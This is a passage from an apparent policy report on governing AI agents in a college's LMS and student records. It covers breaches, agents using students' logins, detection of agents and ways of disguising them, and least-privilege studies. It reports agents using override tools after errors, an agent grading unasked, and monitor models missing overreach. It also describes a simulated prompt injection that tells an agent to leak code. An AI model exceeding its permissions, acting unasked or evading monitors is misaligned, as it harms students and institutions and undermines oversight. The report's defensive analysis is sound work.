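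*Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that the Canvas breach affected 8,809 institutions. The attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people (Treisman, 2026, *Canvas is back online, but questions — and final exam disruptions — linger*). On 7 May they used a second flaw to post a ransom note, and Instructure took Canvas offline in the middle of final exams. Instructure later reached an agreement for the attackers to return and delete the data, but conceded in a fact sheet that there is "never complete certainty" with criminals. *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that the effects in Britain appear to have been limited.

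*Privacy Commissioner’s Office Publishes Investigation Findings on the Data Breach Incident* (2026), from Hong Kong's privacy regulator (PCPD), covers four institutions affected by the Canvas breach, including City University of Hong Kong, where it exposed data on 146,969 students and staff. All four had assessed Canvas's security before adopting it, put security requirements in their contracts and monitored compliance. The regulator found no violation of the law but still advised them to store less personal data on such platforms and to set retention periods. In the United States, Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026) similarly told institutions to confirm that connected vendors have no unnecessary access to student data.

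A college can take every reasonable step to check a vendor and still lose whatever data the vendor holds. Giving agents less data would not have prevented or reduced this breach, because the attackers took the data from Canvas itself. It would limit the damage if an agent's vendor were breached later. If the company behind the tutor keeps a copy of every student's messages, the college has created another store as sensitive as the one in Canvas. Little could be stolen from the company if it received only four facts to answer a question and then deleted them.

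Deleting the data matters as much as choosing which fields to share. 1EdTech's contexts expire, but expiry doesn't erase copies saved in an agent's notes or a vendor's logs. Larkfield's contract would have to require the vendor to delete those copies.

### The service as a target

To compile contexts, the service needs access to every system it draws on. An intruder who controlled the service could request the same facts about every student, already assembled and cross-referenced. IST notes that a breach of one such central store, the student information system PowerSchool, affected more than 60 million students and 9 million educators.

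Some of 1EdTech's plans would add to the risk. It expects agents to outnumber learners, so it suggests that the service store each canonical context briefly instead of querying the college's systems again for every agent. Those stored contexts contain more data than any single agent is allowed to see. 1EdTech also leaves open whether a college, a regional body or a commercial vendor would host the service. The college would still set the policy if a vendor hosted it, but a vendor that compiled contexts for hundreds of colleges would be as attractive a target as Instructure.

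If a college now has ten products with accounts that can each read the whole LMS, replacing those accounts with one well-guarded service would leave attackers fewer ways in, although a successful attack on the service would expose more. Larkfield could limit the damage by having the service obtain a short-lived token for each request, as the registrar's agent does for a transcript, instead of giving it standing access to all records. The service should delete stored contexts within minutes, and its logs should record which fields it released but not their contents, so that the audit trail doesn't become another copy of the student records.

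With only a tutor and a registrar's agent, Larkfield can rewrite each tool to return fewer fields and doesn't need a new service. A context service starts to make sense when many agents from different vendors need facts from the same few systems.

### When the agent knows too little

1EdTech's brief treats withholding information from an agent as a harm in itself. It compares an agent without enough context to a substitute teacher with no notes on the class, or an adviser who meets a transfer student without seeing her record. Such an agent may refuse to help, give generic advice that is wrong for the student, or make something up.

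The study planner could easily fail in this way. If a cautious administrator hid Ruth's extra exam time from it, it would prepare her for a shorter exam than the one she will sit. The plan would look sensible, and neither Ruth nor the planner would have an obvious sign of the mistake.

The context should therefore list the categories of data that the college has withheld, so that the agent can tell "no special arrangements" from "arrangements not disclosed" and ask Ruth whether anything else affects her exam. The college should include the same notice for every student, because a notice that appeared only for students with arrangements on file would reveal that they had them.

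Ruth can then decide whether to tell the planner. For more serious questions, such as whether she can graduate, she shouldn't have to guess which missing fact matters. Each term, Larkfield could have an adviser check a sample of the agent's answers against the full record. If an answer was wrong because the agent lacked a fact, the college would add that field for that kind of question. It could also try removing fields that never seemed to affect an answer.

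## Should an agent ever use a person's login?

All four approaches depend on the college knowing when an agent is at work. If Ruth gives an agent her password, the LMS treats the agent as Ruth and lets it reach everything she can. Some colleges want the LMS to block such agents, while others expect students to use them anyway and would rather offer an approved way for agents to get access.

### Two records of one submission

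Suppose Ruth has her own agent hand in a lab report. The log entry depends on how the agent got in:

| Field | Agent uses Ruth's password | Ruth delegates to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Lab report 6 submitted | Lab report 6 submitted |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 21:14 | 1 December 2026, 21:14 |
| On behalf of | Student 20418 | Student 20418 |
| Carried out by | Student 20418 | Study agent 7 |
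| Permission | Everything student 20418 may do | Submit files in Chemistry 110 until 18 December |

The first entry records an impersonation and is identical to the one Ruth would leave if she uploaded the file herself. Anthology's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* describes the same problem in the Blackboard LMS, where an agent with a student's credentials does not show up as a separate app or user. The second entry requires a token that names both parties, like the one for Ruth's transcript.

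If the agent uploads the wrong file, the instructor can see what happened from the second entry, and the college can cancel that one permission. With the first entry, Ruth can say that she never submitted the file, and nobody can check whether that's true. To end the agent's access, she has to change her password and close any open sessions.

NIST's core argument against credential sharing, made in August 2026, is that a shared password prevents a system from verifying who is making a transaction. The damage is worst where a system requires non-repudiation, meaning that people can't credibly deny what they did. NIST's examples are payments and health information, but non-repudiation is also necessary for a grade book.

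Staff logins carry the greater risk. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* repeats a report that the Comet browser, which has a built-in agent, logged into Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked. If that happened in an instructor's session, the grades would appear in the log as the instructor's.

Agents that the college runs should therefore never use a person's login. Larkfield can give the tutor and the registrar's agent their own accounts, so it has no reason to lend them anyone else's. A student's agent is harder to deal with because the college neither chose it nor controls it.

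Neither log entry shows who wrote the lab report. Ruth could write it and have the agent upload it, or she could upload a report the agent wrote. Better access records would help only in the first case. Much of the argument over students' agents confuses the two cases.

### Einstein

In February 2026 the company Companion launched Einstein, an agent it marketed as a stand-in for a student. Landymore reported in *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas* that the website promised Einstein would log into Canvas every day, watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework. Einstein had "a full virtual computer with a browser", so it could use Canvas as a student would.

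Landymore could not tell whether the claims were true. Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, thought the product was probably a hastily built wrapper around the open-source agent OpenClaw, but couldn't say whether it was a hoax, a failed launch or a piece of theatre.

A reporter for The Atlantic enrolled in a free online statistics course and had Einstein do the work (*Is Schoolwork Optional Now?*, 2026). Einstein completed eight modules and seven quizzes in under an hour and earned a perfect score, though it took one quiz 15 times. This is good evidence that it could complete a self-paced course with quizzes. The larger claim, that it could keep up with essays and discussions in a college's Canvas course for a whole term, remained unverified.

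Companion first toned down its website, promising to prepare flashcards and study plans instead of finishing assignments overnight. It then took the tool down on 26 February. Its chief executive, Advait Paliwal, said he had received a cease-and-desist demand from CMG Worldwide, which licenses Albert Einstein's name for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, according to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of 'Einstein AI' spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026). However, UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in Wind Part 272* (2026) reprints a note that Paliwal had received a letter from Instructure, and The Atlantic mentions several letters. The trademark complaint came before the removal, but it may not have been the only cause.

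None of these accounts attributes the removal to a technical block, and the removal barely changed what students could do. The University of Missouri System also lists a demonstration in which OpenAI's general-purpose agent logged into Canvas, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment.

Students who used Einstein also had to trust an unknown company with their university login. Damien Williams, who teaches philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina, told Times Higher Education that this was "extremely dangerous", because the same login opens students' email and financial aid portals.

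### The case for blocking

Calls to block agents predate Einstein. On 31 October 2025, the academic senate of Foothill College in California sent a letter, *Urgent Feature Request to Prevent Agentic AI Systems from Accessing Canvas* (2025), to the technology chief of its district, Foothill-De Anza, asking the district to file a formal request with Instructure. The senate wanted Canvas to detect and block agents that imitate student actions, stop outside agents from getting into student accounts through OAuth or similar methods, and give administrators a dashboard of suspicious patterns. California Virtual Campus, which coordinates online courses for the state's community colleges, also pressed Instructure for detection and blocking in *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025).

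The best argument for blocking agents is that it protects students who depend on online courses. More than half of American college students took at least one last year, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*. A campus can go back to handwritten exams, but that is harder for a course whose students never meet. Anna Mills, an English professor at the College of Marin, argues in 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* that if online courses lose their credibility, people who work full time or raise families and can't come to a classroom will lose the most.

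The senate's second request could backfire, though. An agent that connects through OAuth leaves a record of its name. If Canvas closed the OAuth route but not browser access, students who wanted an agent would have to run it through a browser, which leaves no trace of the agent.

Instructure's advice had a similar gap. It recommended that colleges let only administrators create personal access tokens, which are strings that a Canvas user generates so that another program can call Canvas with that user's permissions. Restricting these tokens is sensible, since they are much like the static API keys that NIST criticises. But an agent that works through a browser doesn't need one. It signs in with the student's password, or starts after she has signed in, and then clicks the same buttons she would. A code sent to her phone doesn't stop the agent if she is willing to enter it.

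Instructure's *Enforcing User Agent Header for Canvas API Requests* describes another measure with the same limit. Canvas will reject calls from programs that don't state what software they are. In March 2026 Instructure postponed enforcement to 20 June because many partners' calls still didn't comply. The rule makes it easier to keep track of honest programs, but a browser agent usually sends the same label as an ordinary browser.

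### How well an LMS can detect an agent

LMS vendors disagree about whether they can detect agents, which they must do to block them. Blackboard says that no LMS vendor can reliably detect an agent, much less block one. Goodman (2026), in *Field Notes*, a post for the rival system Moodle, says that Moodle can. She points to a plugin that records how a user types and moves around the site as well as what the user submits. Thibault, who maintains the plugin, reports in *Agent Detection Lite* that it has been tested with four browser agents and that 31 sites use it. Goodman gives no error rates, and her post promotes a partner's product.

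The two claims are compatible. Thibault's company, Cursive, concedes in *Yes You Can Detect AI Agents in Your LMS* that standard logs are not enough to distinguish a student from an agent, and argues only that fuller logs are.

Research suggests that websites can tell agents from people, at least in the laboratory. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. They trained a classifier on the recordings and measured its F1 score, which equals 1 when there are no missed cases or false alarms. The classifier scored about 0.82 using browser details such as screen size and fonts, 0.9994 using typing, scrolling and mouse movements, and 1 using both. Many agents paste text or fill a field directly, and those that type vary far less than a person does. A commercial service from Cloudflare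 detected only one of the seven agents.

Older detectors are bad at spotting agents because they were designed to tell humans from simple bots. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested four such detectors in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, and three of them classified between 30 and 39 per cent of agents as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors caught every agent, even when the agents replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements. The agents were still detectable because Playwright, the software that controlled their browser, doesn't produce the stream of small signals that a physical mouse does.

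A college shouldn't discipline anyone based on these results, impressive as they are. Neither team tested its detector in an LMS. Choudhary and colleagues took their human data from people solving CAPTCHAs, while their agents filled in forms and read web pages, so some of the difference between humans and agents may come from the tasks. Wang and colleagues tested on a fifth of their recordings, about 109 of which came from humans. Even with no false alarms in 109 recordings, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3 per cent. If Larkfield's students submit 20,000 assignments a term, a rate of 3 per cent would mean about 600 are wrongly flagged.

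It might be more likely to flag students who dictate their work or can't use a mouse, because entering text in blocks or leaving no mouse movements could resemble an agent's behavior.

Agents' behavior can also change. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to type instead of pasting, Claude switched to keystrokes, but they were less than a millisecond apart. A developer who wanted to hide an agent could add human-looking pauses. Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people.

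It would be simpler if agents identified themselves, but they don't yet do so reliably. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents on online surveys and found that they identified themselves inconsistently. Some educators have asked AI companies to make agents declare themselves inside online courses. The companies have resisted, citing privacy and security, according to Digital Trends' *AI agents are sitting through students’ online courses*.

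### A registered route for students' agents

Couper expects students to arrive at college with their own agents, which he thinks will know more about their learning needs than any agent the college provides. His design for sharing student data lets an agent on a personal device receive data, subject to the college's policy like any other recipient.

Convenience is one reason to let an agent use a person's login. Ruth may want one assistant that combines her deadlines with her shifts at work, and the college's tutor will never see her shifts. Accessibility is a stronger reason. A student with limited use of her hands might dictate a chemistry report but struggle with the six screens it takes to submit it. An agent can upload the file without doing any of the chemistry for her. A blanket block would remove that help, and the student would have to explain her disability to get it back.

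At Larkfield, a registered route could be a page in the LMS where Ruth connects an agent and chooses what it may do. She could let it read her deadlines and marks and upload files to assignments whose instructor allows it, but not open quizzes or post in discussions. The agent should also be unable to read classmates' discussion posts, because Ruth can read them but has no right to pass them to a company. Her permission would expire at the end of term. An agent from an outside company could prove its identity with a portable credential.

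A registered route for agents won't stop a student who wants an agent to take her quizzes from handing over her password. It does give honest students an alternative to sharing a password, and it lets the college ban password sharing without also banning harmless help. Preventing cheating still depends on how assignments and exams are designed.

Honest students will use a secure alternative only if it is less trouble than typing a password into the agent. NIST says that credential sharing will continue unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". It also says that organisations have little or no control over the agents that consumers bring and may struggle to tell them from people. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is looking at ways to give agents their own means of signing in, tied to the user's identity, but this work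 is at an early stage. Until an LMS supports something like this, a college may have to let a disabled student use an agent in her own session, with a written note of what the agent does for her.

In EdTech Magazine's *What Can Higher Ed IT Do About the Agentic AI Cheating Crisis?* (2026), Josh Callahan, the security chief of California State University, argues for reducing the demand instead, by making student tools easy enough that students don't want or need agents. A six-screen process for submitting a file is worth fixing for everyone, but fixing it would not give Ruth her combined calendar.

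### What would settle it

Two trials would answer most of the factual questions. The first would test detectors in a working LMS with volunteers who face no penalty, including students who use dictation, screen readers or only a keyboard. The agents should include some released after the detectors were trained and some told to avoid detection. If Larkfield can investigate 20 false alarms a term by hand, it needs a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1 per cent on its 20,000 submissions. Showing that with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 human submissions with no false alarms. Blocking would be practical if a detector passed this test and still caught most of the new agents. The college could still use a detector that failed to see which courses have a problem, but shouldn't use it against individuals.

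The second trial would offer the registered route in half of a college's online courses and ask students in all of them, anonymously, whether they had given an agent their login and for what. If password sharing fell clearly in the courses with the route, the college should open the route to everyone. If sharing didn't fall because students found the page awkward, the college should improve the page. If most students wanted the agent to do their coursework, no access the college could approve would satisfy them, and it would do better to spend the money on supervised exams.

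## Do agents keep to the access they need, and does human approval help?

A college that gives an agent its own account still has to decide how much the account may do. Tight permissions take work to write and sometimes block legitimate requests, but neither of the two alternatives that researchers tested in 2026 did well enough to replace limits on access. Both alternatives grant the agent broad access, and rely either on the model to use it sensibly or on a person to approve its actions.

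### What agents do when a tool fails

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents choose a more powerful tool than they need. It has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including education. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools. Three are standard tools, and three have extra authority, such as the ability to skip an approval step or change every user's records at once. Any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing a more powerful tool is a mistake only if a standard one would also work.

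The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a notice that a server is down for maintenance, but a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work the first time. The agent has five turns, and it fails if it uses a powerful tool before trying every standard one.

In a scenario that could easily happen at Larkfield, a user asks an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small model, to enrol a student in introductory biology and mentions that the student has the prerequisites. The agent calls the tool that submits enrolments through an adviser and gets an error with an instruction to retry. It then switches to an administrator's tool that overrides the enrolment rules, without trying the two remaining standard tools. This student did qualify, but the same call would have enrolled a student without the prerequisites.

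Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B failed in 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10 per cent. Even the better models got worse as errors accumulated. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after one standard tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

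A later experiment, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, included runs without errors. In those runs, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1 per cent of scenarios, but when there were errors it used one too early in 56.6 per cent. An agent that behaves well in a vendor's demonstration may therefore behave quite differently on the first morning of registration, when the SIS is overloaded.

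Ordinary safety training doesn't fix the needless use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but one model's rate of needlessly using powerful tools fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent, and the other's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. This makes sense, because enrolling a student is a legitimate request that the model has no reason to refuse.

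### Instructions, training and labels

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to use the least powerful tool that will do the job and to retry at the same level before moving to a more powerful one. Yang and colleagues found that this helped, but less so once tools had failed. Further training helped more. They trained models on good examples, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with standard tools. This cut Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, with little change in its general abilities.

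However, training may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks of their own. The share of similar but unseen tasks that it completed safely rose from 64.4 to 98.5 per cent. Its failure rate on ToolPrivBench barely changed, from 45.2 per cent before training to 45.0 per cent after.

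The researchers then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, and the rate fell to 38.1 per cent. Adding a least-privilege instruction lowered the rate to 26.7 per cent. The same instruction had lowered the untrained model's rate only to 41.2 per cent, so the training seems to have made the model better at following the instruction.

A college can rarely retrain the model inside a vendor's product, but it can often change the descriptions of the tools. The later experiment tested this on eight models. Its researchers added a label to each tool that gave its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most, as percentages of all scenarios:

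| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

Labels alone halved the first figure but barely changed the last. The agent tried all three standard tools, got an error from each, and then used a powerful one. ToolPrivBench doesn't count this as a failure, although a second call to any standard tool would have worked. The instruction had a larger effect than the labels because it told the agent to retry.

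Even under the best condition for each model, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the tasks without using a powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among them, mostly because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts that as unfinished, but a registrar would probably be content with it, because the clerk, Tom Birch, can try again in ten minutes.

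The information on the labels matters too. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time didn't measurably reduce the early use of powerful tools on any of the eight models, and early use rose on most of them, clearly on two. When the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the costs with random numbers, the labels kept most of their effect in a small test on two models. An agent may therefore follow a wrong label as readily as a right one, so Larkfield should write the labels itself rather than accept them from the tool's supplier.

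Newer models may choose better than these. Still, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had held back a new model after tests in which the model reportedly had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

### Making the agent pay for access

The labels in that experiment showed a cost, but the agent was never charged. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), by three of the same four researchers, proposes charging it. An agent would start with a small set of baseline permissions and could borrow more for a limited time, up to an outer boundary set by its owner. Each loan would draw on a budget that refills slowly, and the agent could see the price before choosing a tool. It could also return a permission early to save some of its budget.

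The price per minute of everything the agent has borrowed is

s × Σ h·w

where w is the power of each borrowed permission. The suggested values are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's permissions. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking for more. The factor s applies to the whole session and rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of powers:

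s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already contains. One such combination is text from strangers, sensitive data and a way to send things out, which is the basis of Meta's "Rule of Two".

Suppose the registrar's agent reads the shared mailbox. It has met one of the three conditions, so φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. It then asks to read Ruth's record, which would raise φ to 2/3 and s to 3. With w and h both at 1, the loan uses 3 units of the budget a minute. If the agent also asks to send a document outside the college, φ would reach 1, so the software that issues the permissions denies that request, however much budget is left.

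Giving up access to Ruth's record wouldn't help, because the record's contents are still in the text the model is working from. Parkinson and colleagues would require an exception that the owner approves, or a trusted step that passes clean information to a new session. Birch's transcript form could serve as that step if the new session started from the details he had confirmed and never included the email.

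The budget also limits how much extra authority the agent can hold over time:

∫ e dt ≤ b + r·t

The left side adds up the power of the borrowed permissions, e, over t minutes. On the right side, b is the starting budget and r is the refill per minute. With a budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the total over an hour can't exceed 900 unless the owner approves a top-up. This limit holds even if an attacker controls the model, as long as every route to the college's systems goes through the issuing software. A forgotten password in a configuration file would bypass the limit.

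Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a simulated coding agent that reads a hostile message telling it to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private code stores but doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth. The scheme stops it from publishing anything, because that would complete the forbidden combination.

The simulation's numbers were chosen to make the behaviour easy to see, so it isn't evidence that the scheme works. Nobody has yet tested whether agents spend such a budget wisely. The experiment with labels suggests that seeing a cost affects the order in which an agent tries its tools more than what the agent finally does.

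The formula also counts minutes, but a program can copy a thousand student records in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their limit restricts exposure, not harm. If misuse of a permission can't be undone, they would either forbid that permission or have a person approve each use.

### Can a model write its own permissions?

Someone has to decide what belongs in the baseline. If the model could read the task and list the access it needs, that would save a good deal of work.

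In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested models with AuthBench, a set of 120 command-line tasks. The model sees the task and the files and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. The researchers then check whether the agent can finish the task under that policy and whether an attack succeeds.

Leading models often wrote policies that both left out access the task required and granted access to sensitive files it didn't require. A college therefore can't correct the policies just by telling the model to be stricter or more generous. More reasoning time didn't help either. It made each model more consistent in its tendency to grant too much or too little access.

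Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first worked through the task and listed everything it might need, then checked whether each entry was necessary. This reduced successful attacks on every model tested. It also helped the overly strict models complete up to 15.8 per cent more of the tasks that involve sensitive files. Larkfield could use the same method to draft permissions, which the registrar, Margaret Doyle, would then review.

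She would still have decisions to make, because there may be more than one smallest set of permissions. Suppose the agent has to find a student's number, and the SIS offers two permissions that allow it, one that also reveals home addresses and one that also reveals enrolments. Neither permission includes the other, so both are minimal. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one minimal set for about 30 per cent of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2 per cent of tasks in Google's. It recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission. Doyle can judge which one her students would mind less, and she only has to do it once.

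### What happens when a person has to approve

Deciding once on a permission is different from approving an agent's actions all day. NIST warns that frequent requests cause consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending login requests to a victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop.

If Birch approves an action out of habit, the log is also misleading, because it shows that he authorised something he never really considered. NIST adds that an agent that can ask its user questions can ask for a password, so Larkfield's approval screen should never have a password field.

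Most of the measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless and should be approved.

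In a controlled study from the same August article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in the session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

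The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Using both checks would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, a small gain for the amount of clicking required.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test, and the testers were not protecting their own work. An experienced clerk who knows what a normal transcript request looks like might do much better. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent also compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. But the result fits NIST's warning, and a college that relies on human approval should have some evidence that its own staff do better than these testers.

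A second model that reviews the agent's actions can also miss overreach. In March, Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17 per cent through. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. Tu and Tu cite outside tests in which the reviewer missed as many as 81 per cent of such actions, and more than a third of the actions never reached it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

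### Saving approval for the decisions that matter

People pay more attention to some approval requests than others. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, but only 3 per cent of its requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections were probably about the quality of the plan rather than safety, but they still show that people were reading. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. The person agrees to a whole course of action once, and the agent doesn't have to keep asking. This protects the college only if software outside the model then holds the agent to the plan.

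By the earlier estimate, staff might face 36 to 120 questions a week if the registrar's agent asked about every new permission. Perhaps five would involve something serious that the college couldn't undo. Fixed rules can settle most of the others, which would give Birch time to check those five properly.

Asking less often won't be enough by itself, though, because even early in the session about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command. The question also has to show Birch what is wrong. "Complete pending transcript request?" gives him almost no information, while "Send 20 students' transcripts to an address that none of them gave?" makes the problem hard to miss. Parkinson and colleagues want such explanations to come from facts held by the software that issues permissions. If the agent writes the explanation, hidden text in an email can influence the explanation too.

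Larkfield can test whether approval works in its own office. Over a term, the IT office could slip 20 bad requests for invented students into Birch's queue and count how many he refuses. The college should tell staff that it runs such tests, and it should not discipline anyone over the results. If Birch catches 19, his approval is a useful safeguard, but if he catches 4, the college should redesign the screen or replace the approval with a fixed rule.

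### Which limits belong outside the model

The simplest way to stop the registrar's agent from forcing an enrolment is to withhold the tool that does it. ToolPrivBench makes powerful tools available to test whether agents use them unnecessarily, but a college has no reason to do so. Software outside the model should also decide whose records the agent can open, where it can send them and when its access expires. Systems such as MiniScope enforce such limits even when the model has been fooled.

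The model can reasonably decide which standard tool to try first and when to give up and tell Birch that the SIS is down. Instructions and labels are useful here because they take little effort and a mistake does little damage.

Better evidence about models could justify looser limits in some places. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models running in auto mode succeeded. However, the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the target model. A college would want tests of its own tools that included outages and adaptive attackers, and it would have to repeat them whenever the vendor changed the model. As with the detectors of students' agents, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

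An agent that passed testing could have wider access to things the college can easily correct, such as appointments or draft replies. This doesn't extend to transcripts, because one mistake can send a student's record to a stranger, and the college can't undo that. No test result would justify giving the tutor a tool for changing grades, since it never needs one.

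## What the governance document should specify

Software outside the model can enforce only the limits that somebody has written down precisely enough to configure. Many policies settle for a clause like this one:

> The agent may access relevant course data.

Two administrators at Larkfield could set up the tutor from that clause with different permissions, and both would be following the policy. One might take "relevant course data" to mean the syllabus and lecture slides, and let the tutor read those. The other might include everything in Chemistry 110, so her tutor could read every student's submissions. She might also let it post comments, since the clause allows "access" and doesn't rule out writing.

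A second draft names the operation and the records:

> The tutor may read course materials and student submissions in Chemistry 110.

That rules out comments, but the administrators could still disagree about whose submissions the tutor may read, or whether it may see a mark that the instructor hasn't released. Nor does the permission end when the course does. A third draft deals with these gaps:

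> While a student enrolled in Chemistry 110 is signed in, the tutor may read the published course materials and that student's submissions, released marks and instructor comments in the course. The tutor may do nothing else. This permission ends on 18 December 2026.

Larkfield can test whether a clause is precise enough by having two administrators each configure a test copy of the LMS from it, without conferring, and then sending the same requests to both copies. If a request succeeds on one and fails on the other, some word in the clause needs a definition. "Enrolled" might cause a mismatch, because one administrator may count students who are only auditing the course. "Relevant" and "as needed" will almost always cause one, because they leave the decision to whoever configures the LMS.

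Rules for an agent with a dozen tools are easier to check in two tables than in pages of dense prose. The first table, an identity entry, states which agent the rules cover and who is accountable for it. The second, a permission schedule, lists what the agent may do.

### The identity entry

The registrar's agent might have the following entry. Calder, its supplier, is invented.

| Field | What to record | Example |
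|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | A name that no other agent or person uses | spiffe://larkfield/registrar-agent |
| Purpose | The agent's work, and any related work it must not do | Handles transcript requests and enrolment changes, but not grades or payments |
| Owner of record | A named person and a deputy | Margaret Doyle, registrar; deputy registrar |
| Supplier | The company responsible for the product, and the contract | Calder, contract of 1 July 2026 |
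| Model version | The exact version, not the product's name | Calder model 3.2, 2 November 2026 |
| Instructions and tools | A hash of the standing instructions and tool list | a41c...07e |
| Issuer and type of credential | Who issues each credential, and what kind it is | Certificate from the college's SPIRE server; access tokens from its sign-on service |
| Lifetime | How long each credential and the account last | Certificate: 1 hour; token: 5 minutes; account: until 31 July 2027 |
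| Storage | Where the private key is, and what can use it | Key store on the agent's server; host program only |
| Maximum time to revoke | The time from a report of trouble until every system refuses the agent | 15 minutes |

The identifier has to belong to only one agent. If three agents share a key, the college can't revoke it for one without stopping the other two. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as principals in their own right.

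A college's governance document should name a person as each agent's owner. This is stricter than the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which also allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a department or a supervising agent. Nobody can hold a supervising agent responsible, and when a whole department is responsible, each member can assume that someone else is watching. If Doyle leaves, her deputy should take over at once, and the agent's account should stop working after two weeks unless someone has formally accepted responsibility for it.

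The owner doesn't have to run the software. In one of IMDA's case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore makes a "use case owner" accountable for how people use a report-writing agent, while the team that built it manages changes to the model. At Larkfield, Doyle would decide what the agent is for and the IT office would maintain its account.

The entry has separate fields for the model and for its instructions and tools because either can change without the other. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running program, and the authority that a person has delegated. The SPIFFE certificate covers only the running program. If someone rewrites the agent's instructions, its certificate remains valid, but the hash in the entry no longer matches them. Delegated authority changes with every request, so it belongs in the access token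 rather than this entry.

When the college buys an agent, some of these fields depend on the supplier. IMDA advises organisations to ask for a separate identity token for each agent, logs of its tool calls, and disclosures about how the supplier handles data. If a supplier can't provide them, the college can choose another product or keep the agent away from sensitive records.

The storage field should also list places where a key must never be stored, including the text the model reads. Aikido, a security company, gives the example of an agent that keeps login keys in its memory, where a later task might reuse them.

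The maximum time to revoke is easy to promise and hard to keep. It has three parts:

R = r + d + t

Here r is the time it takes to reach someone who can disable the account, d is the time that person needs to disable it, and t is the longest lifetime of any credential that a system accepts without checking with the issuer. If these are 8, 2 and 5 minutes, R is 15 minutes. But if it takes an hour to reach anyone at night, R is 67 minutes. Larkfield would then have to put someone on call, stop the agent outside office hours, or write the longer figure in the entry.

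### The permission schedule

Each row of the schedule permits one operation with one tool. Here is the part of the tutor's rule that covers submissions:

| Column | What it settles | Entry |
|---|---|---|
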